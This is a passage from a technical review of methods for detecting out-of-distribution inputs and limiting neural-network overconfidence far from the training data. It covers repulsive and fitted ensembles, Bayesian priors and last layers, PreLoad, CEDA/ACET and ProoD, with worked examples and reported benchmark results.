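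The first term improves the fit, and the second moves the member away from its neighbors.

Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. A second version therefore compares the members' outputs instead of their weights. It compares them on batches of training data because checking every possible input is impossible.

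Applying repulsion only on training inputs limits what it can do elsewhere. In the one-input network, changing the coefficient of $r(x-1.5)$ doesn't change any output the kernel compares, so repulsion can't push that coefficient. Repulsion can still change predictions elsewhere through weights that also affect predictions on the training inputs.

Function-space repulsion has had mixed results. For networks trained on clothing images, with digits as the OOD inputs, it raised the AUROC of predictive entropy from 0.958 to as much as 0.971 and slightly improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, it lowered that AUROC from 0.843 to about 0.79 and accuracy from 85.6% to about 84.8%. The AUROC of a disagreement score rose from 0.736 to as much as 0.758, but stayed well below the ordinary ensemble's 0.843 with entropy. This fits Xia and Bouganis's finding that disagreement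 is often the weaker score on images.

Later work has tried applying the repulsion elsewhere. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists weights, internal features, gradients with respect to the input, and outputs as places to apply it. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a function-space version in astronomy to avoid members that are accurate but all close to the same solution.

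### What an ideal, infinitely large ensemble would do

Both methods are meant to approximate Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over functions before any data are seen. The data then raise the weight of functions that fit them and lower the weight of the others. The ideal ensemble averages over all the functions with these new weights. The functions with high weight would presumably agree near the data and disagree elsewhere.

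*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that uncertainty far from the data depends on the prior. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out $h$, no uncertainty remains at any input, however far it is from the data.

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel behaves as one would hope. It is a prior over functions in which the covariance between the outputs at two inputs depends on their distance:

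$$k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2l^2}.$$

After one training example without noise, the variance at distance $d$ from it is $1-e^{-d^2/l^2}$. This is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of $l$ and 0.9999 at $3l$. Far from the example, the prediction is almost the same as the prior. If the function is the logit difference of a two-class classifier, positive and negative values are then equally likely, and the average probability of each class is 0.5. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) describes such a model as uncertain everywhere at first and more certain only where it has data.

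ReLU networks give a different prior. Without bias terms, their logits scale with the input, so each network predicts the same class along a whole ray from the origin, and each class's share of the vote stays constant along that ray. If functions with 99% of the weight predict survival for a patient, the ensemble's confidence in survival tends to 0.99 as that patient's record is scaled up, even with perfect inference and infinitely many members.

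D'Angelo and Henning compared such priors on a small two-dimensional dataset. They used exact inference for infinitely wide networks and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampling method, for finite ones. Uncertainty followed the data closely with the RBF kernel but not with a two-layer ReLU network. A network with cosine units behaved much like the RBF kernel. The finite networks resembled the infinite ones, so poor approximation of the ideal ensemble doesn't explain the ReLU result.

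The RBF prior is hard to use with hundreds of features. For 588 independent, standardized features, two typical patients are about 34 units apart. With a length scale of $l=1$, every new patient would look completely unfamiliar. With $l=34$, the prior would be hardly affected by a serious error in a single measurement. The covariance between two typical patients is then about 0.61, and an error of ten standard deviations in one feature only lowers it to 0.58.

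Several methods choose a prior over functions first and then train networks to match it. But D'Angelo and Henning point out that these methods all require a specified set of inputs on which to match the prior. In their example, a network with 3,000 hidden units behaved as intended only inside the chosen range.

Uncertainty away from the training data may not always be desirable. On data with a known periodic pattern, a periodic prior had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF prior. The periodic prior also stayed confident outside the training range, because it assumes that the pattern continues. This confidence is justified if the pattern does continue, but it makes uncertainty useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

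Bayesian methods can still help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones. With at most 5,000 training images of digits or CIFAR-10 objects, the Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts. This advantage may not carry over to large datasets, because small ones leave more of the network undetermined.

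### Fitted ensembles

Members can also differ because they learn different tasks. In *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021) group the classes into superclasses and train extra networks to tell the superclasses apart. A class can't be more probable than a superclass that contains it, so the combined score for a class is the lowest probability that any network gives to it or to its superclass.

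Suppose there are four classes, and three networks give these probabilities for an unfamiliar input:

| Network's task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four classes | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A or D against B or C | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| A or B against C or D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The third network contradicts the first, so every class gets a low score. Because the scores don't have to add up to 1, the model can reject all the classes at once.

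An ensemble of 50 ordinary networks trained on digits was more than 95% confident on about 34% of the letters it was tested on. Five fitted ensembles, with 25 networks in total, reduced this to about 15.5%. The method needs no extra data and didn't reduce accuracy, which was 93.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% for five ordinary networks.

Part of the improvement may come from taking the minimum, which lowers confidence on familiar inputs too. On ImageNet, the average confidence of correct predictions was 74.7% for a fitted ensemble and 85.8% for an ordinary one. Kardan and colleagues didn't test an ordinary ensemble that also takes the minimum, so the effect of the superclasses alone is unclear.

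Different architectures may be a better source of diversity on some inputs. With house numbers as the OOD inputs for ImageNet models, the AUROC was 0.38 for two networks of the same design, 0.83 for the fitted ensemble and 0.97 for two networks of different designs. The two networks of different designs were also larger and more accurate, which may explain some of their advantage.

Superclasses don't remove the guaranteed agreement between linear classifiers. A and C are on opposite sides of both two-way tasks in the table. Suppose two linear classifiers, one for each task, both classify the same A point and C point correctly. As an input moves farther in the direction from the C point to the A point, both classifiers' probabilities for A's side tend to 1, and so does the minimum for A over these two tasks.

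### Disagreement on unlabeled data

Other methods use additional inputs without labels, some of which are unfamiliar. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, attach two output layers, or heads, to one shared network. Both heads learn the correct classes of the labeled images. On the unlabeled images, training increases the difference between their entropies,

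$$d(x)=H(p_1(x))-H(p_2(x)),$$

by adding the loss $\max(m-\bar d,\,0)$, where $\bar d$ is the average of $d(x)$ over the unlabeled images and $m$ is a target of 1.2. This pushes the first head towards equal probabilities and the second towards certainty. With 100 classes, the average of two such heads has a confidence of about 0.5. To flag inputs, Yu and Aizawa use the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' probabilities.

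With CIFAR-100 as the training data and resized ImageNet photographs as the OOD inputs, training the members to disagree on unlabeled images reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.962 for an ensemble of five classifiers, each trained without some of the classes. But the unlabeled images were the test images, so the network had already trained on the inputs it had to detect. In a separate test, the network trained with one set of unfamiliar photographs and was tested on another. The error rate was still below 1%, though both sets were cropped in the same way. Accuracy fell by 5%, but using the original classifier for predictions avoids this loss.

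The loss works less well when unfamiliar images are rare. With 9,000 familiar and 500 unfamiliar unlabeled images, the heads would need an average difference of 22.8 on the unfamiliar ones to reach the target without disagreeing on familiar ones, but the maximum for 100 classes is ln 100, or 4.6. In the experiment, the average difference on familiar images rose from 0.05 with equally large groups to 1.08 with this split, and the detection error rose from 0.7% to 3.8%.

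In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) tested the two-headed method on a harder problem, in which the familiar and novel images came from different classes of the same dataset. The method did worse than an ordinary ensemble on all three datasets.

Their own method starts with several copies of a trained classifier. Each copy trains on the labeled data plus the unlabeled images, with a single arbitrary class assigned to all the unlabeled images. For example, one copy learns to call every unlabeled image a cat, and another learns to call every one a truck. The wrong labels on familiar images contradict the labeled data, so the copies learn them late. Training stops before then, while the copies disagree on novel images but still classify familiar ones correctly. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping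 time exists for two-layer networks on data with well-separated clusters. In practice, they stop when accuracy on familiar validation images is highest.

The table gives the AUROC when half of each dataset's classes are novel. The binary classifier learns to separate the labeled images from the unlabeled ones.

| Dataset | Five ordinary networks | Two heads | Binary classifier | Three copies with different labels |
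|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the binary classifier also beat the ordinary ensemble, so some of the gain probably comes from the unlabeled data rather than disagreement. Detection was also far from perfect. A threshold that caught 95% of the novel CIFAR-10 images would also wrongly flag 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble.

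This approach works only if the unlabeled data already contains some examples of what the ensemble should detect. It therefore suits a hospital that can collect a week of X-rays and then search them for a new disease, but not immediate decisions or one-off errors.

### Disagreement on artificial inputs

When no unfamiliar inputs are available, one can make substitutes by altering the training inputs. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) adds noise to training inputs and trains the members to differ from a fixed reference model on the noisy inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses a similar method for satellite and aerial images, with several heads on one network. It blurs each training image with probability 0.3, then trains the heads to classify the clear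 images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. Training the heads to disagree is counterproductive if the system also has to classify blurred images correctly.

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024) train members to disagree on training images that are hard to classify. The method needs no unfamiliar or artificial data and works on ImageNet, where they report that it detects unfamiliar inputs better than many existing methods. However, hard images may be familiar but ambiguous, and more disagreement on them would cause more false alarms.

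*Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) promotes diversity only among the classes that a member does not rank first. This protects accuracy, but it can do little where every member gives the same class a probability close to 1, because almost no probability is left for the other classes.

### Choosing where the members should differ

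A user who has samples of the unfamiliar inputs should start with the unlabeled-data methods and include the binary classifier as a baseline. If the user can only describe these inputs, for example as heart rates with an extra zero, they can generate records like that and train the members to disagree on them. Without samples or a description, anchored and fitted ensembles are reasonable because they reduce accuracy only slightly, but neither guarantees disagreement at any particular input.

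Disagreement at the chosen inputs may not extend beyond them. Take two networks with one input and the same training points as before, at −1 and 1. The first has a logit difference of $4x$ everywhere, and the second has

$$4x-10\,r(x-1.5)+8\,r(x-4).$$

Both networks classify the training points correctly. At $x=3$, their logit differences are 12 and −3, so they disagree as intended, and averaging their probabilities gives a confidence of only 0.52. At $x=20$, the differences are 80 and 23, so both networks give A a probability of nearly 1. This agreement comes from the unit $r(x-4)$, which is off at −1, 1 and 3, so neither the labeled data nor the disagreement training constrains it. Adding $x=20$ to the disagreement training would fix the problem there, but another unit could cause the same agreement further out.

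## Limit confidence without relying on disagreement

Training ensemble members to disagree helps only at inputs where they do disagree. Another approach is to change each network so that its confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data. If that works for one network, it also works for an ensemble of them, because an ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average of its members' confidences.

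### Why a temperature or a threshold doesn't help

The easiest fixes leave the network's weights unchanged. They are temperature scaling and rejecting any input whose confidence is below a threshold, but neither helps where confidence tends to 1 as inputs move away from the training data.

The one-input network from earlier has a logit difference of 4 at A's training point, −11 at $x=10$ and −191 at $x=100$. Dividing by a temperature of 10 gives 0.4, −1.1 and −19.1. Confidence at the training point falls from 0.982 to 0.60, but at $x=100$ it is still above 0.99999999. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because confidence at $x=10$ is 0.99998 without temperature scaling, so any threshold that rejects this input also rejects all the training data.

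With two classes, a temperature can't change the AUROC, because it doesn't change which of two inputs has the larger logit difference. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) tested this on noise images multiplied by 100. For a network that separates two CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was 0.113 with and without a tuned temperature. For a network that separates two handwritten digits, it rose from 0.002 to 0.451. This is probably a rounding effect, because the tuned temperature made that network more confident, and confidences that a computer rounds to exactly 1 count as ties.

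### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function network computes its logits from the distances between the input and stored training points $x_l$:

$$z_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

The $\alpha_{kl}$ are learned weights, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly a training point's influence fades. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and so are the probabilities.

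Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let $\alpha$ be the largest of these sums. Two logits can then differ by at most $\alpha e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that with $K$ classes, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{\alpha}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}.$$

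With $\gamma=1$, ten classes, $\alpha=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of $\sqrt{\ln(100/\ln 1.1)} \approx 2.64$. Larger weights have little effect, since raising $\alpha$ to 10,000 increases this distance only to 3.40.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters much more. As with the RBF prior, $\gamma=1$ would make the network unsure about every new patient, because typical standardized hospital records are about 34 units apart. For a training record at that distance to keep half its full influence, $\gamma$ has to be about 0.0006. The guarantee then starts at a distance of about 109, and a single wrong value in an otherwise typical record has to be off by about 100 standard deviations to reach that distance. If heart rates have a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, a rate of 85 mistyped as 850 is only 51 standard deviations from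 the mean, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be unsure about the record, though it might be.

### Mixing the classifier with density models

Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to get a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* does this by adding two density models to an ordinary classifier. One models the familiar data and the other models outside data, for which the researchers used a large collection of small images. With equal weight on both, the combined probability of class $y$ is

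$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The output is close to the network's own probabilities where the familiar density is much higher, and about $1/K$ for every class where the outside density is much higher. Each density is a mixture of 100 bell-shaped distributions (Gaussians), and training keeps every outside Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so the outside density is always higher far from the data. The paper proves this and gives a formula for how far is far enough.

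A simplified version for the hospital records shows how sharp the switch can be. Use one Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar patients and one with a standard deviation of 2 for outside data, both centered on the average record. At distance $r$ from the center, the logarithm of $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is

$$588\ln2-\tfrac38r^2.$$

A typical patient has $r^2=588$, which gives a logarithm of +187, so the network's probabilities are unchanged. An error of $e$ standard deviations in one feature adds about $e^2$ to $r^2$. The logarithm is still +37 at 20 standard deviations but falls to −47 at 25, so the confidence drops from the network's own value to about 0.5 between those two points. This model would flag the heart rate of 850. Real features are correlated, so the numbers would differ in practice.

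The same construction can certify that confidence stays low throughout a region around a chosen image. The researchers certified such regions around 200 noise images per dataset, limiting confidence to 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred. The search described earlier covered these same regions and fooled ensembles of five every time on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's AUROC for separating noise from real images fell from 0.966 on plain noise to zero on the images found by the search.

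The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly, with a CIFAR-10 test error of 5.8% compared with 5.6% for the plain network. The density models probably don't explain the method's good results on realistic images. With CIFAR-100 images as the OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, the method had an AUROC of 0.942, while a network without density models, trained to give low-confidence predictions on the same outside images, reached 0.953.

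### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer keeps the trained network but replaces the final layer's weights with a distribution, and averages the predictions over it. This still averages over models that may disagree, but the spread of the weights comes from a formula rather than from where a few separate training runs end up.

Kristiadi and colleagues analyze the case of two classes and normally distributed weights. The logit difference at an input then has a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the averaged probability of class A is approximately

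$$p_A\approx\frac1{1+e^{-\kappa}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}.$$

Along a line away from the data, the last hidden layer's outputs eventually grow in proportion to the distance, and $m$ and $s$ grow with them. The 1 under the square root stops mattering, and $\kappa$ approaches $1.6\,m/s$. Confidence therefore levels off below 1. If the mean equals the standard deviation, it levels off near 0.83, and if the mean is three times as large, near 0.99. (The exact averages would be 0.84 and 0.999, so the approximation is too cautious in the second case.)

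A bound below 1 can therefore still be too high to be useful. The general bound in the paper replaces $m/s$ with the length of the mean weight vector divided by the weights' smallest standard deviation in any direction. If the length is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the bound on confidence is 0.9999999. More training data usually makes the weights more certain, which reduces $s$ and raises confidence far from the data.

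Kristiadi and colleagues get the distribution with the Laplace approximation. It centers a normal distribution on the trained weights and sets the spread from the curvature of the training loss, so weights that the data determine precisely get a small spread. The method requires no retraining, and with two classes the predicted class stays the same under their approximation. The width of the prior controls how wide the distribution can be. A wider prior lowers confidence on all inputs, including familiar ones, so they tuned the width to keep confidence high on familiar images and low on uniform noise.

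The theorem covers only two classes, but the experiments also test the method with more. The table gives the average confidence on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 2,000.

| Training data | One network | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

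The last-layer version worked very well on three datasets but failed on MNIST, where its AUROC was 0.096. The title's claim that being "a bit" Bayesian fixes overconfidence is therefore too strong. The method is fast, though. Predicting the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain network and 151 for the version with distributions in every layer. The method made little difference on realistic unfamiliar images. With house numbers as the OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

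### Making the spread outgrow the mean

Confidence levels off because $m$ and $s$ grow at the same rate. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* makes $s$ grow faster. It adds a random function to each logit, equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units whose bends are spread out over the whole input space. Far enough out, a finite network has no more bends, but the added function continues to have new ones, and each adds uncertainty. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance, while the finite network's variance grows with the square. The ratio $m/s$ therefore shrinks to zero. Using the same kind of approximation as before, the paper proves that every class's probability tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$.

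The convergence can be slow. Suppose the mean at distance $t$ is $t$ and the variance is $t^2+0.01t^3$. Confidence would approach 0.83 without the cubic term, but with it falls to 0.82 at a distance of 10, 0.76 at 100 and 0.54 at 10,000. A larger coefficient would speed up the convergence but would also add uncertainty near the data. In the paper's tests on scaled-up images, confidence became nearly uniform at fairly small scaling factors.

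Since the added variance is almost zero near the training data, the basic version does little to limit confidence on unfamiliar inputs nearby. The researchers therefore added the same kind of random function to the outputs of the hidden layers, where such inputs may be further from the training data. They tuned the added variance on familiar data only. The table shows FPR95 (lower is better), averaged over five OOD datasets.

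| Training data | One network | Ensemble | Bayesian last layer | With added variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% |

It beat the ensemble on three of the four datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it still accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images, which the theorem does not cover.

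### An extra class that outgrows the others

An extra class for unfamiliar inputs doesn't solve the problem by itself, because its logit is affine in each linear region like all the others, and another class may have a larger slope. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* gives the extra class a different kind of logit. If $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer, the logits are

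$$z_k=\sum_i w_{ki}h_i+b_k,\qquad z_{\text{extra}}=\sum_i v_ih_i^2+b_{\text{extra}},$$

where every $v_i$ is positive. The researchers call the method PreLoad. With a single feature $h$, suppose class A's logit is $5h$ and the extra class's is $0.1h^2$. At $h=10$ they are 50 and 10, so A wins. At $h=100$ they are 500 and 1,000, and the extra class has a probability of almost 1. It takes over at $h=50$.

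The paper proves that, for any kind of network, the probability of an ordinary class can't tend to 1. This is a weak guarantee, because A's lead in the example still reaches 62.5 at $h=25$, where A's probability is indistinguishable from 1. If the features of a network with bounded outputs level off there, the probability stays at that value. The paper also proves that, for ReLU networks, the extra class has the highest probability far from the training data in almost every direction.

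The ReLU theorem assumes that no two features have the same slopes in the region where the input ends up, but its proof only needs at least one feature to keep growing. The stated assumption would often fail, since any two units that are off both have slopes of zero. The weaker condition fails where all the last layer's units are off, as in the tiny cone of directions for the hospital networks of 2020.

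The researchers trained the extra class on 300,000 random images, then tested it on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six sets of ordinary unfamiliar images and noise. They compared it with an ordinary extra class and with a density model fitted to the features of a plain network. The table gives the FPR95.

| Training data and test | Plain network | Density model on features | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
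|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, multiplied noise | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary OOD images | 51.1% | 38.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, multiplied noise | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary OOD images | 77.2% | 66.0% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

The 20% figures are averages over five runs with an error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce. So an ordinary extra class can work far from the data, but not reliably. The two kinds of extra class did about equally well on the ordinary OOD images, so the performance near the data comes from the outside training images, while the squared features add the guarantee far from it.

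### Training on outside inputs

The squared logit is part of the architecture, so it keeps its advantage whatever weights training produces. Rocha and colleagues warn against confusing what an architecture can represent with what training converges to. That distinction is useful here because some remedies change only the training. Hein and colleagues propose two, both of which use noise images as outside inputs.

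In CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), half of each training batch consists of noise images $u$. The loss is the usual one for labeled images plus

$$\max_k\log p(k\mid u),$$

averaged over the noise images. This term is smallest when all classes are equally likely. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) first changes each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, and then applies the same penalty to the result. During training, the search for the worst image takes 40 steps.

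The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues generated the adversarial noise by running a stronger, 200-step search against each network after training.

| Images | Plain training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
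| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA reduced the network's confidence on noise to the minimum, but small changes to the noise restored almost full confidence. ACET largely prevented this without reducing accuracy. Both methods also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which weren't used in training, but didn't change it on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training data much more.

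ACET also has no guarantee. For digits, the median factor by which noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to $3\times10^{15}$, which is as good as a guarantee in practice. For CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9. For house numbers, half of the images still got more than 95% confidence when the multiplied values were reduced to the valid range.

### Unsure next to the data, confident further out

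It may seem enough to make a network unsure in a ring around the training data, since any path to the outside passes through the ring. In the experiment of Vernekar and colleagues with two clusters in the plane, this left many confident areas further out. A small example shows why. Take the one-input network again, with training points at −1 and 1, and require equal probabilities at $x=3$. This logit difference meets all the requirements:

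$$4x-8\,r(x-1.5).$$

The difference is 4 at $x=1$ and exactly 0 at $x=3$. But its slope beyond 1.5 is −4, so at $x=5$ it is −8 and the network predicts B with a confidence of 0.9997. For the prediction to stay uncertain beyond $x=3$, the network would need another bend there that adds a slope of exactly 4. With any other value, the difference would move away from 0 again, becoming increasingly positive or negative.

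Training a network to choose an extra class far from the data is easier than training it to give all classes equal probabilities there. Equal probabilities require the classes' slopes to be equal, and training rarely makes them exactly equal. An extra class only needs a larger slope than the others, so small errors in the weights don't matter. When Vernekar and colleagues trained a network with a reject class on the same ring of points, it rejected the test points that were further out, though they say they can't guarantee this in general. Both approaches worked when they drew outside training points from the whole square used in the test, but with hundreds of features no training set can cover the space this way.

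Finding points all around the data is also hard. Vernekar and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce artificial examples, to generate points just outside the clusters. Even in two dimensions, these points covered only part of the boundary.

### A certificate for small changes

Adversarial noise calls for a guarantee closer to the data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, report that better attacks broke two published defenses, and argue for proofs instead of tests. Their system, ProoD, trains a second network to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar. The combined prediction is

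$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}K.$$

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the confidence is at most $q+(1-q)/K$, so bounding $q$ is enough to limit it. Meinke and colleagues bound $q$ with interval arithmetic. They start with the lowest and highest possible value of each pixel and calculate the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. If $q$ is at most 0.05 everywhere in a small region around an image, the confidence with ten classes is at most 0.145 throughout that region.

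Interval bounds become loose in deep networks. An earlier method applied them to the whole classifier, so the classifier had to be shallow and reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProoD needs the bounds only for the second network, so the classifier can have any architecture.

The design also prevents overconfidence far from the training data. The second network's final weights are all negative and its ReLU outputs are never negative, so if any of those outputs grows without limit, the logit of $q$ falls without limit and the confidence tends to $1/K$.

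The certificate's usefulness depends on $q$. If the second network mistakes an unfamiliar image for a familiar one, the bound is close to 1 and barely limits confidence. ProoD therefore guarantees that small changes can't make an image it recognizes as unfamiliar look familiar to it, but it may still fail to recognize a new kind of image as unfamiliar.

### Distance-aware networks

Distance-aware networks are designed to estimate how far an input is from the training data. Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, train a network to output the distance to each class instead of a probability. They assume that each class lies on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Around each training point, they estimate the surface's directions from the nearest neighbors, then create new points by moving a known distance at right angles to the surface. The network trains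 on these points and their distances, and rejects an input if the smallest predicted distance is above a limit.

The artificial points all lie in a narrow band around each class. In the experiments, which used only synthetic data, the predicted distance kept rising smoothly beyond the band, but a ReLU network doesn't guarantee that it will. Far enough along any straight line, the network's output becomes linear, and if its slope there is negative, the predicted distance eventually drops below any limit.

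Other methods measure distance or density in the network's features, and fail when different inputs get the same features. The hospital networks of 2020 are an extreme case because their first layers ignored at least 513 of 588 input directions. Requiring inputs a distance $d$ apart to have features at least $cd$ apart, for some positive constant $c$, would prevent this failure, but no continuous function can meet that requirement with fewer features than input dimensions.

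*PRESCRIBE* (2025) predicts how single cells respond to interventions, and uses a density on the features to measure how much evidence supports each prediction. It cites a proof that, if the encoder is a ReLU network, this evidence tends to zero along almost any ray from the origin. The proof requires the features' slope vectors to be linearly independent in each linear region. Even then, it excludes directions that change no feature. A random direction has zero probability of being one of these, but an input can move along one forever without reducing the evidence.

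### What the guarantees leave open

The table compares what each remedy guarantees. Every guarantee applies either to inputs far from the data or to regions where a model has already flagged the input as unfamiliar.

| Remedy | Guarantee far from the data | Guarantee in a region around a given input | Outside data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function network | Near-uniform beyond a known distance | Only beyond that distance | None |
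| Classifier with density models | Near-uniform beyond a known distance | Yes, where the outside density dominates | Images |
| Bayesian last layer | Below 1, for two classes | None | Noise, for tuning |
| Bayesian with cubic variance | Tends to uniform | None | Optional, for tuning |
| PreLoad | Extra class wins in almost every direction | None | Images |
| CEDA and ACET | None | None | Noise |
| ProoD | Tends to uniform if its features grow | Yes, where its second network is sure | Images |

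A guarantee of low confidence far from the data helps with a corrupted heart rate only if it takes effect close enough to the data to cover the corrupted value. PreLoad and the Bayesian methods don't specify that distance, so a user has to measure it, for example by scaling one feature at a time and recording when the warning appears. A range check already catches out-of-range values in single features, so the more elaborate methods are worth using mainly for records whose values are each plausible but impossible in combination.

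Inputs close to the training data are a harder problem, and no change to the architecture can fully solve it. If a patient from a new hospital has the same record as a training patient, any model that sees only the record must give both the same confidence. If the records differ slightly, a model can be confident on one and unsure about the other only if its output changes quickly between them, and it would then also be unsure about some familiar patients. Outside examples help because the model can learn from them which small differences matter. CEDA and ACET use noise as their outside examples, and they had no effect on CIFAR-100 images because noise doesn't contain those differences. For patients from another hospital, the most useful outside examples are therefore real records from other hospitals.
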